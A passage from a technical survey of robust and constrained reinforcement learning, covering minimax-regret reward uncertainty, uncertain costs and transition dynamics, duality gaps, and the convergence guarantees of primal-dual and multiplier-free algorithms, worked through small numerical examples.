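where ν is the occupancy measure of the competing policy. This is linear in λ with a constant that depends on R. Folding in the constant shifts each reward function so that its best policy earns exactly zero, and minimax regret is the worst case over the shifted set.

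Suppose a's reward x lies between 0.2 and 1.8, b's reward is 0.4, and a policy chooses a with probability p and b otherwise. If x is above 0.4, the regret is (1−p)(x − 0.4), which is at most 1.4(1−p). If x is below 0.4, the regret is p(0.4 − x), which is at most 0.2p. These two bounds are equal at p = 0.875, which minimizes the maximum regret at 0.175.

| Policy | Worst-case return | Return averaged over the two extreme rewards | Maximum regret |
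|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (best worst case) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| p = 0.875 (least regret) | 0.225 | 0.925 | 0.175 |
| p = 1 (best average) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because the worst-case return leads to conservative policies. Regret penalises a policy under R only if another policy does better under that same R. It also removes one of the difficulties with comparing utilities, since adding a constant to a candidate reward raises both terms of the regret equally. (The scale of each candidate still matters.)

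They use regret to decide what to ask the person whose reward is unknown. In the example, it is enough to ask whether a's reward is at least 0.4. If the person says yes, choosing a has zero regret under every remaining reward, and if the person says no, choosing b does. The designer never learns the exact reward of a, and using regret avoids the tie that remained after the first answer under worst-case return.

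The difficulty is computational. The best return max_ν ⟨R,ν⟩ is convex in R, so the adversary is maximising a convex function, which reaches its maximum at a corner of the set. With a finite list of candidate rewards, we can solve an ordinary RL problem for each, shift the rewards, and apply the linear program for reward-robust RL. But with upper and lower bounds on 20 separate rewards, the set has more than a million corners.

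Regan and Boutilier avoid listing all the reward functions by starting from a short list. In each round, they find the policy with the least regret on the list, search the full set for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, and add it to the list. In the example, a list with only x = 1.8 leads to p = 1. The search then finds x = 0.2. With both on the list, the answer is p = 0.875, and no other reward function gives this policy more regret. Their tests needed few rounds, but each search can be slow. The search is a nonconvex quadratic problem when written in visit frequencies, because it multiplies the unknown R by the unknown ν. They solve it as an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, or drop the integer requirement and accept a lower bound on the regret.

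Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every instance is unlikely to exist. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some reward function in the set, since the competitor ν is always one of these. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a substitute that is easier to compute, which adds up the regret in each state relative to the actions available there. When the transitions are uncertain instead of the rewards, *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves NP-hardness even for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

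Rewriting an objective as a worst case over rewards does not make it easy to solve. A minimax-regret problem, for example, is exactly a reward-robust RL problem, but it can be intractable even when maximizing the worst-case return over the original reward set is a linear program.

### Utilities that do not fit

A worst-case return is concave in λ, so mixing two equally good occupancy measures never gives a worse result. No fixed reward set can represent an objective for which such mixing does give a worse result. A penalty on the variance of the per-step reward is one such objective. In the two-action example, the variance is 0.36p(1−p), which is zero for either pure action and largest when the agent mixes them equally.

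Skill discovery is a more important case. The algorithm DIAYN trains several policies, called skills, to visit different states from one another. Zahavy and colleagues show that it maximises the average KL divergence from each skill's visit frequencies to the mean over all skills. This quantity is convex, so maximising it does not fit the worst-case form. Minimising it does, and the imitation method GAIL minimises it for an agent and a demonstrator.

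Suppose two skills in the two-action example differ only in how often they choose a. If one skill always picks a and the other always picks b, the pair scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and swapping the two skills gives the same score. Averaging the original and swapped pairs gives two identical skills that each pick a with probability p = ½, and these score 0.

The general form of Liu and colleagues covers such utilities, which reward-robust RL does not, but their convergence theorems don't apply to them. Fenchel duality still produces a game, but the game replaces f with the largest convex function that is nowhere greater than f. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the game's value is then a lower bound on the true minimum, while the cost of the policy it returns is an upper bound. When the two-skill example is written as a cost, the lower bound is −0.69. The game gives the identical skills the same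 value as the distinct ones, and if it returned the identical skills, the upper bound would be 0.

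## Constraints whose costs or dynamics are themselves uncertain

A designer who doubts the reward usually has reason to doubt the costs too. If a cost is 20% higher than expected, the policy can exceed its limit, and the multipliers do not protect against this. In Liu and colleagues' common form, the adversary can also choose the reward, costs and weights together, but the minimax theorem applies only after a change of variable.

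### Rewards, costs and weights in one set

Let ℛ be the set of candidate reward functions and C_k the set of candidates for the k-th cost, all convex and compact. The designer wants the best guaranteed reward among the policies that respect every limit under every candidate cost:

max_λ min_(R∈ℛ) ⟨R,λ⟩ subject to ⟨c_k,λ⟩ ≤ τ_k for every c_k in C_k and every k.

In the common form, the adversary's label is now a reward function R, the costs c_k and the multipliers ξ_k, and the utility is

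f(λ) = −⟨R,λ⟩ + Σ_k ξ_k (⟨c_k,λ⟩ − τ_k).

Since ξ_k is never negative, the adversary always chooses the candidate cost with the highest expected value. The penalty therefore applies to the worst-case violation, as intended.

The product ξ_k c_k causes the difficulty because the adversary chooses both factors. In the two-action example, let the cost c of a lie between 0.8 and 1.2, with the limit at 0.25 and p = ½. The labels (ξ,c) = (0, 0.8) and (1, 1.2) add 0 and 0.35 to the agent's objective, an average of 0.175. Their midpoint, (0.5, 1), adds only 0.125. A concave function would give at least 0.175 there, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply in these variables.

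The remedy is to let the adversary choose y_k = ξ_k c_k directly. The utility becomes

f(λ) = −⟨R,λ⟩ + Σ_k (⟨y_k,λ⟩ − ξ_k τ_k),

which is linear in (R, y, ξ). The adversary may pick any y_k in ξ_k C_k, the cost set scaled by the weight. To see that the new set is convex, take two of its points, (ξ, ξc) and (ξ′, ξ′c′), with weights that are not both zero. Their midpoint has weight (ξ+ξ′)/2, and its second entry is this weight times (ξc + ξ′c′)/(ξ+ξ′). That fraction is a weighted average of c and c′, so it belongs to the convex set C_k. (If both weights are zero, both products are zero too.) The set is also compact as long as the weights are bounded. Relabelling can destroy concavity, as in the case of the squared reward, but here it restores concavity without changing the envelope. Zahavy and colleagues used the same device for convex constraints.

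Sometimes one unknown factor affects several costs, or a cost and the reward. The candidates then form a joint set, and the scaled set may not be convex. The designer can replace the joint set with a separate range for each quantity without changing the constrained problem, which already takes each worst case separately.

### What the protection costs

If a's cost can be anywhere in [0.8, 1.2], the agent must meet the constraint at the highest cost, so it needs 1.2p ≤ 0.25. The best policy is then p ≈ 0.208, with reward 0.525, which is 0.025 less than the 0.55 available when the cost is known to be 1. The policy for the known cost, p = 0.25, would have an expected cost of 0.30 if the true cost were 1.2, exceeding the limit by 0.05.

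The optimal multiplier falls from 0.6 to 0.5, because relaxing the limit by a given amount now allows a smaller increase in p. The product y = ξc stays at 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, the value that makes a and b equally attractive. If a's reward is also uncertain, between 0.7 and 1.3, the worst-case reward is 0.4 + 0.3p. The best p is still 0.208, which guarantees a reward of at least 0.4625.

The shape of the cost set matters as much as that of a reward set. Suppose the costs lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 0), so that b may not be free either. By the norm-ball calculation, the constraint becomes

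p + 0.2√(p² + (1−p)²) ≤ 0.25,

which allows only p ≈ 0.062, with a reward of 0.437. If b could cost as much as 0.3, every policy would break the limit in the worst case. Uncertain costs can thus leave the designer with no acceptable policy, whereas uncertain rewards can only lower the guarantee. Slater's condition changes accordingly, and some policy must have slack under every candidate cost.

In a small known environment, the combined problem is still easy to solve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains how to turn the worst case over a polytope of rewards into a linear program, and the same step works for costs. If C contains the costs with Ac ≤ b, then λ meets the limit τ for all of them exactly when some vector w ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀw = λ and ⟨b,w⟩ ≤ τ. These conditions are linear in λ and w, so they can be added to the linear program.

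### Why uncertain dynamics are different

When the adversary picks the transition rule P, the argument for a zero duality gap breaks down at two points.

When the dynamics are known and the multipliers are fixed, optimizing the Lagrangian is an ordinary RL problem with one combined cost. If the dynamics are uncertain, the worst transition rule for the reward may differ from the worst one for a cost. The Lagrangian then adds expectations from different environments, and no single cost function in a single environment reproduces the sum.

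The other problem is that the policy recovered from an average of two occupancy measures depends on the transition rule P. When P is uncertain, there may be no single policy based only on the current state that gives the average under every transition rule. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of worst-case occupancy measures, one per policy, can be non-convex.

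No simple change of variable helps here, because the flow equations multiply the unknown p(s|s′,a′) by the unknown λ(s′,a′), and the policy has to be the same whatever P is. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) reformulates a constrained problem of this type as a second-order cone program. Such programs are normally easy to solve, but bilinear constraints make this one nonconvex.

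### A duality gap in two states

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* contains an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in state 0 and can stay there or try to leave. An attempt to leave moves it to state 1 with an unknown probability q between 0.25 and 0.75, and from state 1 it always returns at the next step. The main reward is 1 in state 0, and a second reward is 1 in state 1. The agent maximises the worst-case main reward while keeping the worst-case second reward at or above a threshold ρ. The discount factor γ is ½, and the values are discounted totals, not multiplied by 1−γ.

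Let x be the probability that the agent tries to leave. The main reward is lowest when attempts succeed often (q = 0.75), and the second reward is lowest when they rarely succeed (q = 0.25):

worst main reward = 2/(1 + 0.375x), worst second reward = 0.25x/(1 + 0.125x).

If q were known, the two totals would add up to 2, and the best main reward would be the straight line 2 − ρ. With q uncertain, eliminating x gives a best main reward of 3/(1+ρ) − 1. This curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, which produces a duality gap.

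The paper sets ρ = 1 and reports a gap of 21/22, which cannot be right. This threshold is infeasible because no policy guarantees a second reward above 0.222, and the paper's formula for x, which should be a probability, gives 8. The gap also has the wrong sign, since the calculated constrained value exceeds the dual value, which is impossible for a maximisation problem. With a feasible threshold of ρ = 0.2, the best policy has x ≈ 0.889 and a main reward of 1.5, while the dual value is about 1.509. The example therefore still shows that strong duality can fail, but with these parameters the gap is never larger than about 0.027.

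Even a small gap affects which policy an algorithm can find. For every multiplier, the agent's best response is x = 0 or x = 1, never 0.889. Choosing x = 0 earns 2 but violates the constraint, while x = 1 meets the constraint and earns 1.455.

An agent with memory can close the gap. Suppose it tosses a biased coin once, at the start of the run. With probability 0.9 it then tries to leave at every opportunity, and otherwise it stays put for the whole run. Its worst-case second reward is 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.2, and its worst-case main reward is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.455 = 1.509, which equals the dual value. The same paper discusses a 2024 result based on this idea, in which Zhang and co-authors prove strong duality for agents that draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round. Memory helps the agent here, although it doesn't under uncertain rewards. However, in one run in ten the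 agent never visits state 1, so it meets the requirement only on average over the coin.

If the agent commits to a policy before the multipliers are chosen, as in the common form, a large enough set of multipliers again leads to the right policy. For ρ = 0.2, the cap on the multipliers has to exceed 2.5, slightly more than the optimal dual multiplier of 2.45. The duality gap is thus an obstacle for algorithms that swap the order of moves, but the constrained problem remains meaningful.

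### Algorithms with and without multipliers

The robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues alternates between updating the multiplier and moving the policy along the gradient of the worst-case Lagrangian. It raises the multiplier when the policy breaks the constraint in the worst case and lowers it otherwise. A small extra term pulls the multiplier towards zero and steadies the updates. Earlier heuristics put worst-case values into the ordinary gradient formula, which doesn't account for the worst transition rule changing with the policy.

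Wang and colleagues warn that strong duality may fail, and they work on the dual problem knowing that its solution may be suboptimal, although *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* describes their method as assuming strong duality. They prove convergence to stationary points, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and show that the resulting policy is feasible. They keep the multiplier below 2/(ζ(1−γ)), where ζ is the slack of a Slater policy. In the two-state example with ρ = 0.2, ζ is at most 0.022, so the cap is at least 180, while the optimal multiplier is 2.45.

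Stationarity is a weak property in this example. The true optimum x ≈ 0.889 is stationary for a multiplier of about 2.08, but it is a local minimum of the agent's objective at that multiplier, so an agent that improves its policy with the multiplier fixed there will move away from it.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) show in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that the agent's step can fail even when the multiplier is right. They construct a problem with two possible transition rules, in which the main cost is worst under one rule and the constraint cost is worst under the other. At one bad policy, switching actions lowers one cost and raises the other, so the two gradients cancel and gradient descent stays there. The policy's Lagrangian is worse than the best by at least 3γ/16 per step, or about 0.17 for a discount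 factor of γ = 0.9.

Their alternative, the epigraph form, uses no multipliers. The designer picks a target y for the main cost and checks whether any policy meets both the target and the constraints in the worst case. The check searches over policies to reduce whichever is larger, the excess over the target or the largest constraint violation, so it never adds conflicting gradients. Bisection then finds the lowest achievable y. In the two-state example, where the target is a reward, some policy meets the constraints and a target of 1.5, but none meets them with a target of 1.51.

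The paper originally claimed that this method always finds a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws the claim. The proof had replaced a set with its convex hull inside a min-max, which can change the value, as it did for the agent that could not randomise. The erratum also cites a 2026 paper by the same group, which reports that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. With uncertain costs, by contrast, the corresponding problem is a linear program.

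RRPO, the algorithm that gives *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* its name, also avoids multipliers. At each step it estimates the worst-case values of the main reward and of all constraints. If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance, RRPO improves that constraint. If the main reward has dropped below the best level so far, it improves the main reward. When everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy and resets the target for the main reward to the level just reached. (As printed, the algorithm does not change the policy in this last case, so it would stop there. An implementation needs an extra improvement step or a slightly higher target.)

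The paper proves that after T steps, the shortfall in reward is of order 1/√T plus 4ℓc/(1−γ)², where c is the largest difference between two transition rules in the set and ℓ measures how sensitive the visit frequencies are to the transition rule. The second term does not shrink as T grows, so the theorem is compatible with NP-hardness. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and rewards between 0 and 1, total reward is at most 100, so the bound is informative only if ℓc is below 0.0025. An earlier version omitted this term. According to the correction, a method that ignores the uncertainty should have a similar bound, so only the experiments support choosing RRPO over such a method.

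The experiments compare it with CRPO, the non-robust algorithm from which it descends:

| Task | Constraint | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×6 grid with obstacles | expected total cost below 0.2, with cost 1 for hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid | moves slip with probability 0.2 | RRPO learns the longer, safe path and CRPO the shortest one |
| Mountain Car | expected total cost below 4, with cost 1 for each step at a speed above 0.06 | gravity rises from 0.0025 to 0.003 | RRPO has a much lower cost |

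For Mountain Car, the researchers picked the radius of the uncertainty set, 0.0002, by hand from five values. Larger radii made the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust policy. So the improvement depends on a parameter that a designer would have to tune without knowing the true disturbance.

A third experiment compares RRPO with a robust primal-dual method on HalfCheetah, with an energy limit of 0.25 and two million training steps. RRPO ran faster within the limit, while a robust method without constraints scored highest but exceeded the limit. With one task and three random seeds, this is weak evidence that the duality gap held back the primal-dual method. Its multiplier started at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0003, and poor tuning of these settings could produce the same result.

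Other recent work also moves away from duality. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) does so for long-run average costs, and adds that the worst-case Lagrangian is hard to optimise even apart from the duality gap. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) has an explicit opponent disturb the environment during learning. It claims to be computationally efficient and to give the first guarantee for this setting that cumulative reward shortfall and cumulative constraint violation both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Given the hardness result, either its setting is easier than the general one or the efficiency claim takes some difficult planning step for granted.

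### Putting the constraints inside the utility

Chen and colleagues avoid the duality question by using a utility f that is infinite for any occupancy measure that breaks a limit and equals the main cost otherwise. If any transition rule in the set makes a policy break a limit, the adversary picks that rule and f is infinite. If none does, the adversary maximises the main cost. This is exactly the robust constrained problem, and in the two-state example it gives x ≈ 0.889.

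Their convergence theorems, however, assume that f has bounded gradients that change smoothly, which is not true of a function that jumps to infinity. The theorems as stated therefore do not cover robust constrained RL, although the paper lists it among the problems its convex framework includes. The examples for which Chen and colleagues verify all their assumptions use entropy-regularised costs.

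A designer could replace the jump with a smooth penalty, such as M/2 times the squared violation. This fits the assumption on f but allows small violations. In the two-action example with known dynamics and a limit of 0.25, the solution is p = 0.25 + 0.6/M, so M = 60 gives p = 0.26. Larger values of M reduce the violation but also make the gradients change faster, which slows the algorithm.

For utilities that do satisfy the assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove two results. The more general one is for a two-phase algorithm. The first phase searches for a bad transition rule by repeatedly finding a good policy against the current rule and then making the rule slightly worse. The second phase adds a penalty that keeps the adversary close to the rule it found, and improves the policy against this adversary. The output is nearly stationary for both players, which doesn't guarantee good worst-case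 performance. The number of samples grows as 1/((1−γ)²⁵ε¹⁰), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the accuracy. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 10³⁵ before constants.

For s-rectangular sets with finitely many corners, the stronger result guarantees the best worst-case value, with an error of order 1/K after K steps. For a fixed policy, averaging the visit frequencies under two transition rules in such a set gives the visit frequencies under some rule in the set. Because of this and the convexity of f, some corner is always a worst case. The algorithm evaluates every corner, keeps those that are nearly worst, and looks for a direction that improves the policy against all the corners it kept. With 10 corners in each of 20 states, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and Chen and colleagues leave reducing the enumeration to future work.

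There is also reason to check the proof. One step is the claim that, from any policy worse than the robust optimum, a single direction improves the policy against all the relevant transition rules at once. This step does not use rectangularity, so if correct, it would rule out poor local minima in general robust problems. But Kitamura and colleagues report in their erratum that such problems can have multiple local minima. The direction that averages occupancy measures differs for each transition rule, so the error, if there is one, is most likely in the claim that a single direction works for all of them.

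## One algorithm for every case, and whether its proof covers them

Liu and colleagues also propose an algorithm for their common form and show that familiar methods for reward-robust and constrained RL follow the same pattern. However, their convergence proof assumes a utility that curves downwards in ξ. The utility is linear in ξ in both of those problems, so the proof does not cover them.

### An inner loop for the adversary and an outer loop for the agent

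Algorithm 1 keeps a policy parameter θ and a label ξ. In each round, the inner loop holds the policy fixed and takes T steps for the adversary,

ξ ← proj_Ξ(ξ + β ∇_ξ f_ξ(λ_θ)),

where β is a step size and the projection proj_Ξ moves ξ to the nearest point of Ξ if the step has left the set. The outer loop then takes one step for the agent against the new ξ,

θ ← proj_Θ(θ − η ∇_θ f_ξ(λ_θ)).

The agent's gradient is an ordinary policy gradient in which the derivative of the utility plays the part of a cost per step:

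∇_θ f_ξ(λ_θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (∂f_ξ/∂λ)(sₜ,aₜ) Σ_(h≤t) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_h|s_h)].

The cost at step t counts against every action up to and including that step. (With the normalised occupancy measure, a factor 1−γ belongs in front. The printed formula leaves it out, which changes only the effective step size.)

The algorithm estimates both gradients from sampled runs. It uses a first batch to estimate the visit frequencies λ and compute the derivative of f, and a second, independent batch to estimate the policy gradient. For negative entropy the derivative is log λ(s,a) + 1, so the algorithm needs the visit frequency of a state-action pair before it can assign the pair a cost. If f is linear in λ, the derivative is a fixed cost and the policy step doesn't need the first batch. The adversary's step still needs that batch, because the adversary's gradient is −λ in reward-robust RL and the amount by which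 each cost exceeds its limit in constrained RL.

In the two-action example with the limit 0.25, Ξ = [0, 1], and p itself as the policy parameter, the adversary's gradient is p − 0.25 and the agent's is ξ − 0.6. If p = 0.5, ξ starts at 0.2, and β = 0.5, each inner step adds 0.125 to ξ, so the multiplier reaches its cap of 1 after seven steps. An outer step with η = 0.1 then lowers p by 0.04, to 0.46.

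### Existing methods as instances

If Ξ has a single point, the inner loop disappears and the algorithm is plain policy gradient for a general utility. In reward-robust RL, many methods compute the worst reward function for the current policy, exactly or approximately, and then improve the policy under it. This is Algorithm 1 with that computation in place of the inner loop. For a norm ball, the worst reward function has a closed form, which gives the penalty on concentrated visits, so the algorithm needs no inner steps.

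Primal-dual methods for constrained RL update the policy and the multipliers in turn. The multiplier step adds β times the violation and resets negative values to zero, the same as the inner step above. Liu and colleagues' main example is the natural policy gradient method that Ding, Zhang and co-authors published in 2020. It differs in the policy step, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In the two-action example with p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), an ordinary gradient step changes θ in proportion to p(1−p)(0.6 − ξ), and a natural one in proportion to 0.6 − ξ. At p = 0.01 the ordinary step is about a hundred times smaller than the natural one, although the incentive to change p, 0.6 − ξ, is the same.

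This is a fair description of the updates. But primal-dual methods usually take one multiplier step per policy step, whereas the analysis of Algorithm 1 relies on an inner loop long enough to find the worst ξ. The comparison uses an unbounded multiplier set, where a policy that breaks a limit has no worst ξ, so a longer inner loop would only keep raising the multiplier. Primal-dual methods work on that set because they don't run the inner maximisation to completion.

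### The bound and the curvature it requires

A function is μ_ξ-strongly concave in ξ if it falls below each of its tangents by at least (μ_ξ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. The worst label is then unique, and it moves at most L_ξθ/μ_ξ times as far as θ does, where L_ξθ limits how fast the adversary's gradient changes with the policy. The gradient of the robust envelope Γ therefore changes at a rate of at most

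L_Γ = L_θθ + L_θξ L_ξθ / μ_ξ.

The first term is the direct effect of θ on the agent's gradient. The second is the effect through the adversary's response, with L_θξ limiting how fast the agent's gradient changes with ξ. The bound gets large for long horizons because L_θθ contains a factor 1/(1−γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99.

Theorem 2 uses this smoothness to treat Algorithm 1 as gradient descent on Γ. For step sizes η ≤ 1/L_Γ it states that

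(1/K) Σₖ E‖G_Γ(θₖ)‖² ≤ 8(Γ(θ₀) − Γ*)/(ηK) + 20E_θ + (20L_θξ²/μ_ξ²) (1/K) Σₖ E[δₖ²].

Here G_Γ is the gradient of Γ, adjusted for the projection onto Θ, and Γ* is the lowest value of Γ. E_θ is the sampling error of the policy gradient, and δₖ measures how far the inner loop is from satisfying the adversary's optimality condition. When G_Γ is small, θ is nearly stationary but not necessarily nearly optimal.

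With η proportional to 1/√K, the first term shrinks as 1/√K, which is the rate that Liu and colleagues report. Their own bound allows better. A constant step η = 1/L_Γ makes the first term shrink as 1/K, and the other terms don't depend on η. (The residual in the bound should belong to the label that the agent actually uses, ξₖ₊₁, and to the policy θₖ. The theorem's residual pairs ξₖ with θₖ, and the proof later switches to the index k+1 for both. This is easy to correct.)

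For reward-robust and constrained RL, f is linear in ξ, so μ_ξ = 0. L_Γ is then infinite, no positive step size is allowed, and the last term of the bound divides by zero. Theorem 2 therefore covers only one of the three examples that Liu and colleagues give for their framework, the one with a single fixed utility, where the adversary has no choice. It also doesn't cover their language model experiment with Algorithm 1, which is a constrained problem.

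The assumptions also limit the policy class by requiring Θ to be bounded and the gradient of log π_θ(a|s) to be bounded on Θ. Under these two conditions, an action with positive probability under one θ has positive probability under all of them. A class with this property cannot contain every policy, but the minimax equality for θ and the constrained reduction both assume one that does. A large Θ makes the class close to the set of all policies, but the constants grow with Θ.

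### When linearity does no harm

In reward-robust RL with a Euclidean ball, the linearity of the utility does not matter because the curvature comes from the boundary of the set. The worst reward function is R̂ − dλ/‖λ‖₂. Because λ is never zero, this function is unique and changes smoothly with λ. If there are n state-action pairs, ‖λ‖₂ is at least 1/√n, so the worst reward function moves at most d√n times as far as λ. This bound can replace the one from strong concavity, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 2 then holds if the inner loop uses the closed form.

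In the two-action example with d = 1, the envelope is −0.4 − 0.6p + √(p² + (1−p)²), and its second derivative is at most 2.83. This result is also consistent with the convergence theorem of Gadot and colleagues. Liu and colleagues have a separate theorem for norm balls, but it still divides by μ_ξ, so it does not cover this case.

If the set has corners, the worst reward function can jump as the policy changes. In a ball with k = 1, it jumps wherever two pairs tie for the most visits, as they do at the optimum p = ½.

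### An exact limit needs a kink

In constrained RL, the game can't enforce the limit exactly without the kink. If Ξ contains zero, the envelope in the example falls at rate 0.6 as p rises towards 0.25. If Γ were smooth at 0.25, it would still be falling at that rate there, and the agent would gain by going a little further. The agent stops at the limit only if the slope jumps from negative to positive there.

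The jump affects both the convergence measure and the algorithm's behaviour. At p = 0.2499 the slope is still −0.6, so the quantity that Theorem 2 bounds isn't small even though the policy is almost exactly right. If the inner loop always finds the worst multiplier, ξ is at one of the endpoints of Ξ, 1 when p is above the limit and 0 when it is below. With η = 0.1, p then falls by 0.04 or rises by 0.06 at each step, and eventually cycles through 0.26, 0.22, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.30. The multiplier never takes its optimal value of 0.6, though it averages exactly that over the cycle. Reducing η narrows the range of p but doesn't stop ξ from jumping between 0 and 1.

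Optimisation theory has a better measure of stationarity for functions with kinks, which is the distance from p to the policy q that minimises Γ(q) + (q − p)²/2. For p = 0.2499, the minimiser is q = 0.25, so the distance is 0.0001, as it should be. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019), which inspired Algorithm 1, analyses utilities that are concave but not strongly concave for the maximising player. This is the case that fits constrained RL, and the paper's rates for it are slower than for the strongly concave case.

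### Regularising the adversary

A designer can also add the missing curvature by subtracting (μ/2)ξ² from the utility. In the two-action example, the worst multiplier becomes (p − 0.25)/μ, clipped to [0, 1]. It rises gradually once the policy exceeds the limit, so the kink disappears.

The solution moves as well. The agent stops where the multiplier reaches 0.6, which happens at

p = 0.25 + 0.6μ.

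With μ = 0.1, the agent chooses p = 0.31 and exceeds the limit by 0.06. In general, the agent exceeds each active limit by μ times its multiplier. This is again the smooth quadratic penalty on violations, with M = 1/μ, so it has the same trade-off between accuracy and speed.

Theorem 2 gives an idea of how much shrinking μ slows the algorithm. If μ shrinks in proportion to the target accuracy ε, L_Γ grows as 1/ε, and the theorem's first term takes about 1/ε³ rounds to fall below ε², compared with 1/ε² for a fixed μ. The inner loop must also become more accurate, because the theorem divides the inner loop's error by μ.

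Reward-robust RL has the same problem, although it has no constraint limit to violate. If a's reward can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8, subtracting (μ/2)u² from the adversary's objective, where u is the error in a's reward, moves the best policy from p = 0 to p = 0.6μ and lowers the guaranteed reward from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.12μ. The extra term penalizes the adversary for large errors, so the agent prepares for smaller errors than the designer intended.

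Much of this bias comes from centring the extra term at zero. If the designer subtracts (μ/2)(ξ − 0.6)² instead, the envelope near the limit is

−0.55 + (p − 0.25)²/(2μ),

which is smooth and has its minimum at exactly 0.25 for any μ. The designer doesn't know the optimal multiplier in advance but can start from a guess, solve the smoothed problem, and use the resulting multiplier as the next centre. Starting from zero with μ = 0.1, the first round gives p = 0.31 and ξ = 0.6, and the second gives p = 0.25. Optimisation theory calls this the method of multipliers. Larger problems need more rounds, but μ doesn't have to go to zero.

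### A guarantee for averages in a known environment

Liu and colleagues give a result in their appendix that does cover both special cases. In a small environment with known transitions, Algorithm 5 updates the occupancy measure λ directly. Each round, it takes one ascent step in ξ and one descent step in λ, then projects λ back onto the occupancy polytope. It returns the averages λ̄ and ξ̄ over all rounds.

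Theorem 5 measures progress by the saddle gap,

Gap(λ,ξ) = max_ξ′ f_ξ′(λ) − min_λ′ f_ξ(λ′),

which is the difference between the worst case of the current policy and the lowest cost that any policy could reach against the current ξ. It is zero exactly at a solution, and it bounds how far the policy's worst case is from the best possible. With suitable step sizes,

Gap(λ̄,ξ̄) ≤ (D_Λ ℓ_λ + D_Ξ ℓ_ξ)/√K,

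where D_Λ and D_Ξ are the diameters of the two sets, and ℓ_λ and ℓ_ξ are the largest possible gradients. The theorem lists strong concavity among its assumptions, but the proof uses only ordinary concavity, so linear utilities qualify.

For the constrained two-action example with Ξ = [0, 1], the diameters are 1.41 and 1, and the gradients are at most 1.08 and 0.75. The bound is about 2.27/√K, so roughly 52,000 rounds are enough for a gap of 0.01. In constrained RL, a small saddle gap also limits the constraint violation if Ξ extends far enough past the optimal multiplier.

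The printed proof is for a slightly different algorithm from the one listed. In the listing, the agent responds to the new label ξₖ₊₁, while in the proof both players move at the same time, so the agent responds to ξₖ. The theorem still holds for the listed algorithm, but the sum in the proof gains the differences f_ξₖ(λₖ) − f_ξₖ₊₁(λₖ). If f is linear in ξ, an ascent step never lowers f, so these differences are zero or negative and the bound is unchanged, with ξ̄ now averaging ξ₁ to ξ_K. For other concave utilities, the differences add at most D_Ξ ℓ_ξ/√K to the bound.

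A more serious limitation is that Theorem 5 gives no guarantee for the large problems in which people use policy gradients. It applies when the transitions are known and there are finitely many states. In that setting, a linear program already solves constrained RL, and also reward-robust RL for a finite list of rewards or a polytope of them. The theorem is more useful for nonlinear utilities.

### Circling, and the final policy

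The order of the updates affects the individual policies. Suppose the two-action example starts at p = 0.35 with the optimal multiplier ξ = 0.6, and both players take steps of size 0.1. The policy is above the limit, so ξ rises, which pushes p down. By the time p is back at 0.25, ξ is too high, so p keeps falling until the slack in the constraint brings ξ down again. The pair (p, ξ) circles the solution about once every 63 steps.

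If both players move at the same time, each step increases the distance from the solution by 0.5%, so after 100 steps it grows from 0.1 to 0.16. If they take turns, as in the listing of Algorithm 5, the distance stays roughly constant. The final policy does not converge in either case, although the average over a full circle is close to the solution.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show the same behaviour for the 2020 natural policy gradient method on a constrained problem with two actions. They point out that most guarantees for primal-dual methods concern a mixture policy, which draws one of the stored policies at random, while practitioners use the final policy. A mixture takes a lot of memory, and it meets the limits only on average over the draw. Suppose the agent fully optimises its policy for each multiplier, so each stored policy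 has p = 1 or p = 0. If a quarter of them have p = 1, the mixture has the right average cost of 0.25, but one deployment in four has a cost of 1.

This objection has a simple answer in a small known environment, because the recovery formula gives a single policy with the average occupancy measure. There is no such shortcut with neural networks, because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average the occupancy measures of their policies.

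Lu and colleagues therefore want the final policy itself to converge, which is called last-iterate convergence. They start from dual descent, which reverses the two loops of Algorithm 1. The inner loop finds the agent's best policy for the current multipliers, and the outer loop updates the multipliers. They also regularise the agent instead of the adversary, by adding ω times the entropy of its action probabilities to the reward (the symbol ω is not theirs). The best policy for given multipliers is then unique, so the dual function is differentiable and its gradient is the size of the violation.

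In the two-action example the agent's answer to ξ is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(0.6 − ξ)/ω)).

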